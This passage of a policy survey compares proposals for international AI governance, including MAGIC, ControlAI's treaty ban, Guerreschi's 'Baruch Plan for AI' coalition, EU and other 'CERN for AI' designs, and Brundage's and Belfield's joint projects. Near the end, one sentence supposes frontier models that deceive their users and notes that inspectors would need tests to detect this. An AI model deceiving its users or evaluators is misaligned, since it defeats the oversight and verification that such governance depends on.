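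The executive summary does not mention a laboratory, but readers who discussed *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong referred to a body in the plan called GUARD. One of them described the core idea as a kind of Manhattan Project for intelligence with "a ban on competitors", so the joint developer was evidently still part of the plan. The same reader suggested that GUARD raise money by selling shares and subscriptions. Selling subscriptions might have paid for the developer, but would also have given it a reason to release its systems early, a pressure that a monopoly is supposed to remove.

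Other readers doubted that the ban would work. One thought that monitoring large data centres would not stop people from improving their algorithms. Another objected to a rule against AI systems improving other AI systems. ControlAI replied that the rule covered only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. The reader pointed out that this definition includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

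### ControlAI on the Baruch Plan

ControlAI discussed the 1946 proposal directly in its August 2024 essay *Cold War to Code War*. The essay describes the Baruch Plan as a lost alternative to decades of nuclear danger and lists its main features as American disarmament, a general ban on atomic weapons, international control of atomic energy and an end to the veto on atomic matters. It does not explain that the Authority would have owned the uranium and run the plants itself, the part of the plan that most resembles MAGIC.

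ControlAI concluded that the 1946 plan failed because countries dislike giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit humanity. It therefore recommended building trust first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Under SALT, each side could check the other's compliance with less need for on-site inspectors. For AI, countries might begin with common technical standards, outside audits and shared code repositories. An international organisation could later promote and fund safe uses of AI, giving its members a stake in how fast the technology advanced.

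Zaidi and Dafoe found that sovereignty was only one cause of the failure, and audits or shared standards would not have made the staged handover fairer to the Soviet Union. Sharing code could even do harm, since it might help a distrusted rival build stronger systems, and MAGIC was supposed to keep that kind of knowledge secret.

The essay names the 1946 plan and calls for an organisation with "ambitious aims", but it does not propose a laboratory with a monopoly. The texts by Miotti and ControlAI that do propose one do not mention the plan.

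### A prohibition without a builder

In June 2026 Miotti, by then head of ControlAI, published "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence" in the magazine Persuasion. He calls an international prohibition the only solution. The United States would ban superintelligence development at home and then work with other countries on a verifiable agreement. If anyone outside the group tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between their intelligence services.

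Much of the enforcement would still depend on hardware. Miotti points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, that only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to produce them, and that Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make this kind of monitoring impossible within a few years.

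This proposal no longer includes the joint laboratory. Nobody would be allowed to build superintelligence, and Miotti argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including itself, to do so. He does not explain why he dropped MAGIC, but he now sees no technical solution that would keep people in control, and he fears that even if one scientist found one, another company or country could still rush ahead without it. The two proposals may differ less in practice than they appear to, because MAGIC was to stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe. Without a breakthrough, it too would have enforced a ban while its researchers looked for a solution.

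The new ban is also narrower in one respect. The 2023 limit would have held everyone except MAGIC to about the level of ChatGPT, whereas the 2026 essay proposes banning superintelligence and gives no FLOP figure. Companies could presumably keep building stronger models until they approached the treaty's definition of superintelligence. Someone would have to judge when they had, which is harder than counting FLOP.

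Without a laboratory, the plan also offers less to the countries that join. A reply in Persuasion the following month dismissed fears of runaway superintelligence as science fiction and argued that a ban could deprive humanity of tools against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. Miotti could have answered in 2023 that MAGIC would look for medical breakthroughs and share them with every member. He now has to rely on ordinary AI to provide those breakthroughs, and on governments fearing superintelligence enough in 2026 to give it up for safety alone.

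Other proposals keep MAGIC's idea of a joint laboratory. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* builds on MAGIC and proposes an international organisation that would gather most of the computing power used for frontier AI in a few secure facilities and coordinate safe development there. Member states could monitor the work themselves and intervene if it exceeded agreed limits.

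## 2023 to 2026: campaigns for a "Baruch Plan for AI"

Miotti and his colleagues promoted MAGIC without naming the 1946 plan, but Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist who heads a Swiss non-profit called the Trustless Computing Association, has built a campaign around it. In *Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* (October 2023), he compared OpenAI's Sam Altman with Bernard Baruch because both were leading American businessmen who had called for global control of a new technology. Altman had also mentioned the US constitutional convention of 1787 as a model for governing AI. Guerreschi used Baruch's plan as a model for what to create and the 1787 convention as a model for how to agree on it.

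### An AI development authority in Geneva

In May 2024, Guerreschi (2024) asked in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* whether states should repeat the atomic design for AI. He thought the dangers and benefits of the two technologies were similar in scale, but that dangerous AI would be much harder to keep from spreading. He suggested Geneva as the seat because nearly every UN member already has a mission there.

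The next month Guerreschi put "Baruch Plan for AI" in a headline. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had just founded a company to build safe superintelligence. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* (2024), Guerreschi urged Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to follow Oppenheimer's example instead and write an "Acheson-Lilienthal Report for AI". Other News republished the article with the claim in its title that only such a plan "can save us".

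Both articles describe the 1946 plan at some length, and several of the details are wrong.

| What Guerreschi wrote in 2024 | What the Americans proposed in 1946 |
|---|---|
| National programmes, public or private, would build the plants under licence | The Authority would own and run the dangerous plants; licences covered only the safer reactors |
| The Authority would not develop more destructive weapons | The Authority alone would do research on atomic explosives |
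| Plants would be located "equitably" around the world | The Authority would spread them so that seizing one gave no lasting advantage |
| A board of 11 states would govern without a veto | The consultants proposed no voting rule; Baruch wanted to stop states from using a veto to protect violators |
| Control would eventually extend to biological and chemical weapons | The Authority would control atomic energy; Baruch only hoped that other weapons might follow |
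| Acheson was secretary of state and Lilienthal headed the atomic commission | Acheson was under secretary and Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority |
| The Soviet Union made a "similar" proposal | The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and would not give up the veto |

The first two errors matter most because they make the Authority sound like an inspection agency with unusually wide powers. They leave out that it would have done the dangerous work itself, which is what makes it a precedent for an AI laboratory.

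He also calls the plan a proposal for a democratic world government, arguing that the Authority would have had a near "monopoly on violence". But the Authority would have had only token guards, and national armies would have kept all their non-atomic weapons.

### Three agencies in one organisation

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, led by the Trustless Computing Association, proposed three bodies for the new organisation. An AI Safety Agency would set worldwide standards and enforce a ban on developing, training, using or researching dangerous AI. A Global Public Benefit AI Lab would build the most capable AI that people could still control. An IT Security Agency would develop and certify computer systems that rival governments could all trust, both for confidential diplomacy and for the controls on frontier AI. Inspection would depend on systems like these, because a government is unlikely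 to open its data centres to inspectors if a rival might use their equipment to spy.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes a laboratory run as a joint venture between states and AI companies. Companies that joined would contribute staff and intellectual property in return for a share of the revenue and permanent access to the Lab's technology. They could still develop and sell their own models "within some limits". Companies that stayed out could operate legally unless the Safety Agency classed their work as dangerous. The proposal therefore combines a pooled laboratory with an inspectorate, although the initiative calls the Baruch Plan its most appropriate inspiration, ahead of CERN and the fusion project ITER.

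The Lab could still become an exclusive developer. The initiative would be willing to merge it with the superpowers' projects into one global laboratory. The Safety Agency could make the Lab the exclusive developer sooner by classing everything more capable than the Lab's own models as dangerous. The Agency would have a reason to do this, because the Lab would need to earn money and both would belong to the same organisation.

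The initiative asked for at least $15 billion in initial funding for the Lab, mostly through project finance, in which investors fund a project and are repaid from its income. Member states would help by agreeing in advance to buy the Lab's services. The initiative expected the amount needed to keep the Lab at the frontier to grow five- to tenfold every year, which would bring it to between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion after two years. By comparison, the initiative put CERN's spending at $1.2 billion a year. Project finance suits projects with predictable income, such as toll bridges, better than a laboratory that may have to withhold its best product because it is unsafe.

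The search for investors is also in tension with the promise of democratic control. The initiative planned to issue non-voting shares to limit the influence of private money, but it sought between $50,000 and $300,000 from early investors and offered them "decision-making influence".

The initiative proposed "translucent" oversight for the most dangerous material, such as the weights of very powerful models. Selected delegates of states and independent researchers would examine this material in confidence, much as parliamentary committees review secret intelligence. All other important material would normally be open source.

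The Lab might also build superintelligence. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi proposed that it run a sizeable research programme on the subject, in case it had to build superintelligence before a less careful competitor did. That would put the Lab back in the race that joint development was meant to end. The initiative also considered that the organisation might decide, after wide consultation, to "intentionally unleash a Superintelligence" if it judged that best for humanity.

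### A constituent assembly instead of a veto

Guerreschi blamed the failure of the Baruch Plan on the veto in the UN Security Council. He therefore wanted states to write the AI treaty in a constituent assembly, a temporary body convened only to draft a founding document. American states held one in 1787, after five of them had met at Annapolis the year before. The convention approved a draft by majority vote, ratification by nine of the thirteen states was enough to bring it into force, and the rest had joined by 1790.

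For AI, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. Seven or more states from different parts of the world meet in Geneva and agree on the assembly's mandate and the rules for electing it.
2. Other states can join at any stage. The United States and China can apply too, but neither may take part until the other has joined.
3. Votes are weighted by population and gross domestic product (GDP). Citizens elect 20% of the delegates directly, a random draw selects 5%, and governments presumably choose the others.
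4. The delegates work on a single draft treaty, instead of trading rival ones, and decide by majority or supermajority.
5. States ratify the treaty, and early members receive temporary economic and voting advantages.

The initiative justified counting GDP in the vote weights by pointing to differences in power and to the three billion people who cannot read or have no internet access. Members would have to bring literacy and internet access to nearly all their citizens by a fixed date, and the weight of GDP would meanwhile fall to zero. If every country joined and population and GDP counted equally at first, the United States, with about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its output, would begin with roughly 15% of the votes and end with 4%. Its government would consider that loss before signing. China, with about a sixth of both population and output, would stay at around 17%.

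The veto was also less important in 1946 than Guerreschi suggests. The Soviet Union used it only after the talks had deadlocked. Without it, the American resolution would have passed, but Soviet scientists would still have been building a bomb, and the Soviet Union could have refused to join the treaty. Majority voting in an assembly would also have given Stalin more reason to fear being outvoted.

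Guerreschi accepts that the treaty must eventually include the great powers, but argues that their approval should be "the end goal and not the starting-point". Starting without every state worked for the American constitution because nine states could form a useful union without the other four. A ban on dangerous AI is different, since the states most likely to join early have no frontier AI companies and would give up very little. The rule that the United States and China must enter together would also, in practice, give each a veto again, because either could keep the other out by staying away.

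*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024) gives other states two reasons to begin anyway. They would get advanced AI from the Lab and a stronger position in later negotiations. Guerreschi hoped that Taiwan, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel would join early, because the superpowers depend on them for parts of the chip supply. That dependence gives them leverage, but China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory and would probably refuse to enter an assembly that had admitted Taiwan as a state.

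Guerreschi also cited the International Criminal Court, which grew out of a campaign by Trinidad and Tobago and a coalition of non-governmental organisations and now has well over a hundred member states. The Court shows that small states can start a serious institution. But the United States, China and Russia never joined, and a laboratory or ban without the United States and China would not end the AI race.

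The assembly addresses one problem of 1946. The United States wrote the Baruch Plan by itself, whereas a draft by many states might contain a fairer timetable for handing over computers and knowledge. It is doubtful that there is time to write one. The American states, which already shared a congress, needed about four years. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a supporter of a global citizens' assembly on AI concedes that there may not be enough time left for it.

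### Members, advisers and money

Forty people signed the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), including Richard Falk, an emeritus professor at Princeton, and Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister. Joining carried no legal obligation. Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* (July 2024) presented a successor that would unite NGOs first and states later. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025), he gave the date of its formal launch as 18 December.

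By early 2026 the coalition claimed ten member NGOs and more than 40 advisers with current or former affiliations to institutions that included the US National Security Agency, the United Nations and Princeton. These affiliations do not mean that the institutions support the plan. One NGO's membership has outside confirmation, because PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, announced in *CBPAI* that it belonged to the coalition.

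The claims about governments and companies are harder to check. In 2024 the initiative reported meetings with the UN missions of four African and South American states and talks with three of the five leading AI laboratories, but did not name them. In 2026 the coalition's membership summary still listed only NGOs.

Guerreschi also said that five prominent people had independently called for or endorsed the Baruch model: Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, Ian Hogarth and Nick Bostrom. He quoted Bengio as calling the plan "an important avenue to explore", which falls short of endorsing an AI authority. Bostrom discussed the plan in *Superintelligence*, but not as a design for AI research. Hogarth's essay about the Island does not mention the Authority, though he may have discussed it elsewhere. Tallinn is not entirely independent, because the draft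 programme for the coalition's Rome symposium, *The ASI Race*, lists his Survival and Flourishing Fund as its seed funder.

The coalition has had little money. Its first request on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, was titled *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* and raised nothing. In it, Guerreschi estimated that the Lab would cost "several hundred billion dollars" and reported more than 1,500 hours of volunteer work, half of them his own. The first likely cause of failure he listed was a lack of support from the superpowers.

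A second Manifund page was more successful. By December 2026 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reported $60,000 from Tallinn's fund and $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, who distributes grants on the site. A Manifund organiser approved Kidd's grant in a public comment, which corroborates the coalition's report of that grant. Guerreschi had also announced another $45,000 from Tallinn's fund in mid-2026. The coalition was spending about $7,500 a month and needed a further $30,000 to cover the next 90 days.

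### The turn to President Trump

In January 2025 Guerreschi argued on LessWrong that the world couldn't rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, because other states would refuse to obey very strict bans they had not helped to write. A year later he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that even a treaty signed by 100 nations would be useless without those two countries, and that everything was now "in the hands of two men", Trump and Xi Jinping. His later view is more realistic about who can stop the race, but his earlier objection still applies, because other states have little reason to accept intrusive inspections under a treaty that two governments write for themselves.

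Xi had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, so the coalition concentrated on Trump. It planned to reach about a dozen people who might influence him, including Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV. A 356-page memo analysed the beliefs and interests of each and suggested how to persuade them. The coalition called the treaty "The Deal of the Century" and made use of the fact that Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, the day Trump was born.

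In October 2025 Guerreschi toured San Francisco and Washington. He counted more than 85 contacts, 23 of them officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His other totals vary between accounts. One lists 18 meetings with people in national security, and another lists eight contacts in national security and four intelligence officials. These counts do not show whether he changed anyone's mind.

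LessWrong readers were sceptical when Guerreschi posted the plan there as *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty*. Guerreschi argued that Trump needed a historic success because his approval ratings were low. One reader compared this to backing a gambler because he is deep in debt and badly needs to win. Another liked the idea but wondered whether "odd and not-well-connected" people were the right ones to carry it out. Guerreschi replied that he had grown up among the very wealthy in Italy, spent years in Miami Beach society and come second in a national golf championship.

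The administration's record gave him a little encouragement. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, attacked the whole idea of global AI governance and associated it with an authoritarian world state, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The coalition then put its hopes in a meeting between Trump and Xi in April 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026) and said that the two had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Salvador, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, 2026). Guardrails would fall far short of an international authority, and there is no evidence that the coalition had anything to do with them.

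The coalition held a roundtable in Washington in September 2026 and then replaced the series with private consultations. It claimed "working channels" to four of the twelve people it wanted to reach. In its appeal to donors that December, it called for a binding treaty led by the United States and China and did not mention the Lab. By then its campaign, though named after a plan for joint development, was mainly for a prohibition.

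### Other uses of the precedent

Other campaigners for a treaty also asked only for a ban, but did not use the Baruch Plan's name. RealClearPolitics' *The AI Deal of the Century* (July 2025) urged Trump to dismiss those who wanted to compete for superintelligence and to negotiate an agreement against it. The article warned that a race could make data centres into missile targets and an invasion of Taiwan more tempting. In 2026, nearly two years after ControlAI's essay on the Baruch Plan, Miotti likewise asked only for a ban.

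Those who cite the plan disagree about how close it came to success. Guerreschi has called it humanity's greatest missed opportunity, and his initiative says it nearly achieved its goals. The blog Bayesian Investor argued more modestly that it "wasn't hopelessly far from working" and that today's powers are further from a cold war than those of the late 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe found many causes for the plan's failure, which gives less reason for optimism.

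*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, a June 2026 post on the blog Signore Galilei, draws a more cautious lesson. It attributes the plan's failure only partly to the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance to build a bomb and admit inspectors, in return for an American promise to disarm later. A better voting procedure would not have changed those terms. The blogger tentatively suggests that one powerful monopoly may be "far less feasible than a partial, targeted enforcement agency" such as the IAEA, whose powers are much weaker than the Authority's would have been.

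However, the IAEA was easier to create partly because it left the great powers' weapons alone. That compromise was still useful because an agency could slow the spread of the bomb to other countries while the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs. With superintelligence, the greatest danger comes from the most advanced developers, and most of those are in the United States and China. A partial agency for AI could leave out small companies, older models and countries with few chips, but it would have to inspect the United States and China, which are also the states best able to refuse.

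## 2024 to 2026: what a CERN for AI came to mean

Guerreschi named his campaign after Baruch, but most people who wanted governments to build AI together invoked CERN. European governments founded CERN in 1954, after a devastating war, to do peaceful science together, as Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, recalled in a 2024 analysis. That history makes CERN easier to promote as a model than Baruch's plan, which Stalin rejected.

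The name "CERN for AI" leaves the project's purpose and structure open, though. In a 2023 course project, Darryl Wright complained that it was unclear whether the proposals were meant to make AI safer or more capable. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, later held a debate on whether a CERN for AI should train frontier models, develop useful applications or do basic research, and whether it should be one facility, a network or a shared fund.

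The Simon Institute, which sent a speaker to that debate, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the label. It reportedly found four different things under it:

- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories;
- an international safety institute that tests models;
- a way to give Europe competitive computing power;
- a joint project to build frontier models.

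These meanings overlap, since a European laboratory could fit the first, third and fourth at once. They also don't distinguish a monopoly from a competitor. LAION's open supercomputing centre and MAGIC would both be joint projects to build frontier models, but only the MAGIC proposal would make it illegal for anyone else to build them.

### Who else could build

Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" are older than the European debate. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has used the phrase since 2018, according to its *CERN for AI*. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) published a design that pairs a CERN for AI with an inspectorate. The Centre for Future Generations (2024), a Brussels think tank, worked out a European version that September. A few months later Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, described a merger of the leading efforts in *My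 recent lecture at Berkeley*. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, raised the idea again in January 2026.

| Proposal | What the joint body would do | Could others still build the most advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2017 | Teach machines to read | Yes |
| CLAIRE, since 2018 | Run publicly owned AI infrastructure | Yes |
| LAION, 2023 | Train open models | Yes |
| Hogarth's Island, 2023 | Try to build "God-like AI" in isolation | No |
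| MAGIC, 2023 | Build advanced AI slowly and safely | No |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Host frontier training runs in one facility | Apparently not |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2024–2025 | Build trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe | Yes |
| Brundage, 2024 | Grow into the leading developer | Undecided |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Take the final steps to AGI | He did not say, but he was discussing a worldwide pause |

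Only three of the nine would close the field to others, and two of those date from 2023. The third, the Future of Life Institute's design, would use chips to enforce the arrangement. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. Import restrictions would keep chips from the rest, as in Belfield's inspectorate. This threat works best against countries that import their chips, so the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones, would have to restrain itself.

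### The European laboratory

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a CERN for AI in her political guidelines of 18 July 2024 to make Europe more competitive. Seven weeks later the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published its first report, *CERN for AI*, which made trustworthy AI the laboratory's core mission and recommended pursuing it through several lines of research at once. The report estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, which the think tank calculated to be a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

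The case for spending so much was largely economic. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) quoted Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who found that no EU company founded from scratch in the past fifty years was worth over €100 billion. All six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were founded in that period. Petropoulos and colleagues thought European hospitals and manufacturers were slow to adopt AI partly because they didn't trust it, and that systems built in Europe would help. They also wanted to strengthen Europe's cybersecurity and solve the scientific problem of making advanced AI reliable.

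Their blueprint has two tracks. In the first, programme directors would have wide freedom to fund work at universities and companies, as directors do at ARPA, the American agency for high-risk research. In the second, the laboratory's own teams would do the work that needs secrecy or close cooperation. The research would include studying how models work internally, training large models and improving the hardware.

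Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing its models. The first members would be EU and EEA countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later at lower tiers of membership, without receiving sensitive technology. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a form of partnership under the EU's treaties. Petropoulos and colleagues hoped this structure would let it move like a start-up while remaining accountable. They did not include the United States or China among the founders, so the plan was not a way for the two leading AI powers to stop racing.

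The EU's science advisers backed a distributed version of the idea, an institute called EDIRAS that would combine existing facilities with heavy investment in new ones. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who had long campaigned for a CERN for AI, told Science|Business that a moonshot needs "a visible focal point". He worried that governments could implement EDIRAS by renaming ineffective projects they already had. A Commission source replied, in effect, that member states would struggle to agree on where to put a central facility. In Europe, dispersal was also a way to avoid that dispute, whereas the 1946 plan dispersed its plants for security.

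The EU has since set up a programme that slightly resembles several of these plans but closely matches none. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a planned €200 billion of investment from the EU, industry and other sources, including €20 billion of EU money. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) quoted Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, who called the amount very promising but asked where the facilities would be and how they would be run. Another expert saw no need to start from scratch, since the EU already had a supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC.

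The EU also has AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics computing power. *Compute for Good* (2024) suggested using them as a pilot for a CERN for AI, but Petropoulos and colleagues thought the factories lacked the scale and concentration for frontier work. The Commission later drew up RAISE, a plan to support AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations objected that RAISE was meant to be a source of computing power for academics, an ARPA-style funder and a frontier laboratory all at once, and risked failing at each.

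The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* went further and denied that any of the Commission's initiatives followed the CERN model. It cited the confederation of laboratories behind CLAIRE, by then called CAIRNE, on why CERN had succeeded. According to the confederation, an international treaty gives CERN political legitimacy and stable finances, and purely public funding protects its decisions from private interests. By that standard, the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint does not follow the CERN model either, because it relies on contributions from companies.

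### A competitor, not a monopoly

A laboratory trying to catch up has to assume that other developers will keep operating. The European one would earn part of its income by licensing technology and renting out computing power, in competition with companies that sell the same things. Reddel and Pataki quote Draghi's warning that Europe might become totally dependent on foreign models. A European model would reduce that dependence by giving buyers another choice, but the foreign models would remain on sale. Even if the EU outlawed private frontier training, its law would apply in Europe, and most leading developers train their models elsewhere.

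The budget is also that of a challenger, at between €10 billion and €12 billion a year if spread evenly. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. They draw hope from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the American leaders with relatively modest resources, and argue that new training methods have made money less decisive. But the leaders can use the same methods with more chips. DeepSeek showed that a newcomer could get near the front, which is encouraging for a European laboratory but also means that advanced AI may be harder to restrain, because its development may not be confined to a few rich companies.

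### Brundage's merger of the leaders

Brundage wanted to combine the leading developers, whereas the European laboratory would compete with them. In his plan, many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, which would in time become the leading developer. One practical reason he gave was that the best experts on safety and security work for different organisations, so each expert helps only one of them, and perhaps not the one with the most dangerous model. Another was that a project with a large lead could take its time.

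He proposed four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. The members develop chips and data centres secure enough to keep the strongest attackers from stealing model weights. Outside experts, perhaps from the US National Security Agency, regularly try to break in.
2. They test one another's models for flaws, use AI to speed up safety research, and agree on how much risk to accept. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be tolerable for the next advance in capability.
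3. They pool computing power, engineers and research secrets to take one system, or a small number, well beyond human intelligence.
4. They spread the benefits, for instance by giving people remote access to the strongest systems and by distributing weaker copies.

Security comes first because anything the project invents before it is secure will probably be stolen. Companies could then commit in steps, so that none has to take a large risk at any one moment. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also make commitments that bind them only once enough others have joined.

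Brundage wrote that it "may or may not be illegal, frowned upon, etc." for companies to compete with the project, depending on how far the project had progressed. The project would not cover smaller models or slower chips. Early on, while some countries had not joined, there might be no international law against frontier development, and members would monitor outsiders through surveillance and espionage, as governments already do. The proposal therefore starts with a pooled laboratory and could end with an exclusive developer, but it does not commit members to a ban.

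Until there is a ban, the project's safety depends on its lead, and a lead is hard to build from voluntary contributions. Suppose five companies have equal computing power and each gives 1%. The project then has a twentieth of the computing power each company started with, and it becomes the largest developer only after every company has given more than a sixth. If one of the five stays out, the project can never have more than four times the outsider's computing power, even if the other four give everything. By Belfield's figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew roughly tenfold a year between 2019 and 2023. At that pace, a fourfold lead equals about seven months of growth.

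Brundage thought shared knowledge would widen the gap. The project would take in research ideas from around the world and let only some of them out, partly by keeping its own teams from learning one another's secrets. He conceded that this might make the project harder for outsiders to trust, that outsiders would limit how long it could slow down, and that he had not solved the problem of competition with China.

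He also took the danger of concentrated power seriously. He proposed keeping the AI in one project but distributing authority over it, with wider approval for riskier decisions and some decisions made by people chosen at random. Without random selection, a member with a secret programme could vote to delay the project while its own programme caught up.

Unlike the MAGIC paper, Brundage's essay discusses the atomic precedent directly. He calls his idea "a lot like the Baruch Plan" because it would consolidate the development of a critical technology, and accepts that it might fail in the same way. He sees two differences in its favour: companies developed AI, whereas a military project developed the bomb, and the best chips all depend on machines from a single firm, ASML. The first is not clearly an advantage, because shareholders would also have to agree. He takes no specific mechanism from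 the 1946 plan, and says he disagrees with much of what the campaign for a "Baruch Plan for AI" proposes.

The people who proposed these designs knew one another's work. Brundage thanked Hausenloy, Belfield and Reddel for comments, and Petropoulos and colleagues thanked Brundage and Belfield. They still used the same label for different institutions, though Brundage wondered whether he should keep using it.

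### Hassabis at Davos

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company agreed to one, to give regulators and society time to adjust. "I think so," he said, according to a Robert Wright newsletter reprinted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He said he had always hoped developers would collaborate as AGI approached. He described an international equivalent of CERN in which the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to decide what people want from the technology.

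He did not propose a law against rivals, but he explained why a partial effort would fail. He said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright pointed out that this made the answer safe to give, since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Even so, the head of a leading laboratory had described joint development as something for the last stage before AGI. Neither a European-style catch-up laboratory nor Brundage's project in its early years would meet his condition.

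### A research centre without the best models

A CERN for AI could also do safety research and leave building frontier models to companies. Chatham House examined this version most closely. It could supply things that everyone needs but no company has much reason to pay for, such as tests of a model's robustness, tools for auditors and datasets for detecting harmful bias. It would also give researchers who dislike commercial work somewhere else to go. CERN's constitution could also serve as a model. Each member state sends one government delegate and one scientist but has a single vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so no country can block them alone.

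Chatham House saw serious obstacles. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers took a decade to build CERN's largest accelerator, and although a data centre can grow faster, chips were scarce. Laboratory tests would miss harms that appear only when people use a system in a particular setting. A centre devoted to safety would probably not own the most capable models, so it would depend on companies for information, learn of problems late and have trouble attracting people who wanted to work at the frontier. If it did attract them, it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, as Ho and colleagues had also feared. The companies might also come to dominate the centre. Chatham House concluded that the idea was credible for some parts of safety research but might turn out too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

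By 2026, critics who favoured an AI treaty considered the idea a distraction. They accepted that merging the leading companies during a pause would make AI safer, but did not expect the companies' leaders to agree to it. Without a pause, they argued, a new public laboratory would be one more developer, probably two or three generations behind, and a research centre with no power over companies would not change their incentives. They wanted governments first to agree on red lines (limits that no developer may cross) and then to create an agency like the IAEA to verify compliance.

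The racing model described earlier shows why a new laboratory has poor options. In the example, with speeds of 0.8 and 0.7, the leader had to keep its safety level just under 0.1. Adding a public laboratory with a speed of 0.75 that is willing to drop every precaution lowers the leader's safety level to just under 0.05. If the laboratory instead insists on a safety level of 0.5, its score is only 0.25, and the others race as before. The best argument for building the laboratory is a possibility the model leaves out, that it discovers a way to make safety slow every developer down less. The Centre for Future Generations claims that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety, against 50–90% in some other industries, so there may be useful work that nobody is doing.

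The critics also assume that the main shortage is of political will and enforcement, and that more research would not help much. This separates research from enforcement too sharply, because an inspector enforcing a red line against models that can deceive their users needs a reliable test for deception. Miotti had admitted in 2023 that experts did not know how to produce evidence of that kind.

A centre also does not have to own the strongest models to study them. Chatham House thought an intergovernmental body might be well placed to negotiate access on behalf of many researchers, who could then compare models from different companies. Brundage suggested letting outside scientists examine the internal workings of the most capable systems on site or through specially built connections, so that the weights never leave the building. Ho and colleagues had noted that older models may be enough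 for some of this research. The rest would require companies to grant access to their newer models. Leading laboratories had promised access to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubted how much those voluntary promises would mean without regulation.

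## 2025 to 2026: an AGI project run by a coalition of states

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the United States to start a "Manhattan Project-like program" and race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers how the government could run such a project, and warns that a careless one might damage national security more than the status quo. Belfield reports that people repeatedly asked him whether the United States should include its allies in a Manhattan Project for AI, and he thought it should. Forethought, a research organisation, published a more detailed plan for a coalition in January 2026. Belfield and Forethought would both start with a small group of democracies, because they consider a worldwide project unrealistic.

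### From CERN to a fighter jet

Belfield had earlier proposed something closer to CERN. In July 2024, the Future of Life Institute published his design for an inspectorate and a single facility for frontier training, for which it recommended a grant of $15,000. In a longer paper, dated September 2024 and released in 2025, Belfield kept the inspectorate but replaced the CERN-like facility with a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership".

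Belfield attributed the change to the military value of AI. CERN, the fusion reactor ITER and the International Space Station could include rival states because their work had few military uses, but a frontier model might be a vital strategic asset that a spy could steal. He concluded that a joint project between the United States and China was "neither feasible nor desirable". He thought the F-35 fighter programme was a closer precedent. The United States leads it and Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, while allies share the cost and get technology and early access according to what they pay. He admitted that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

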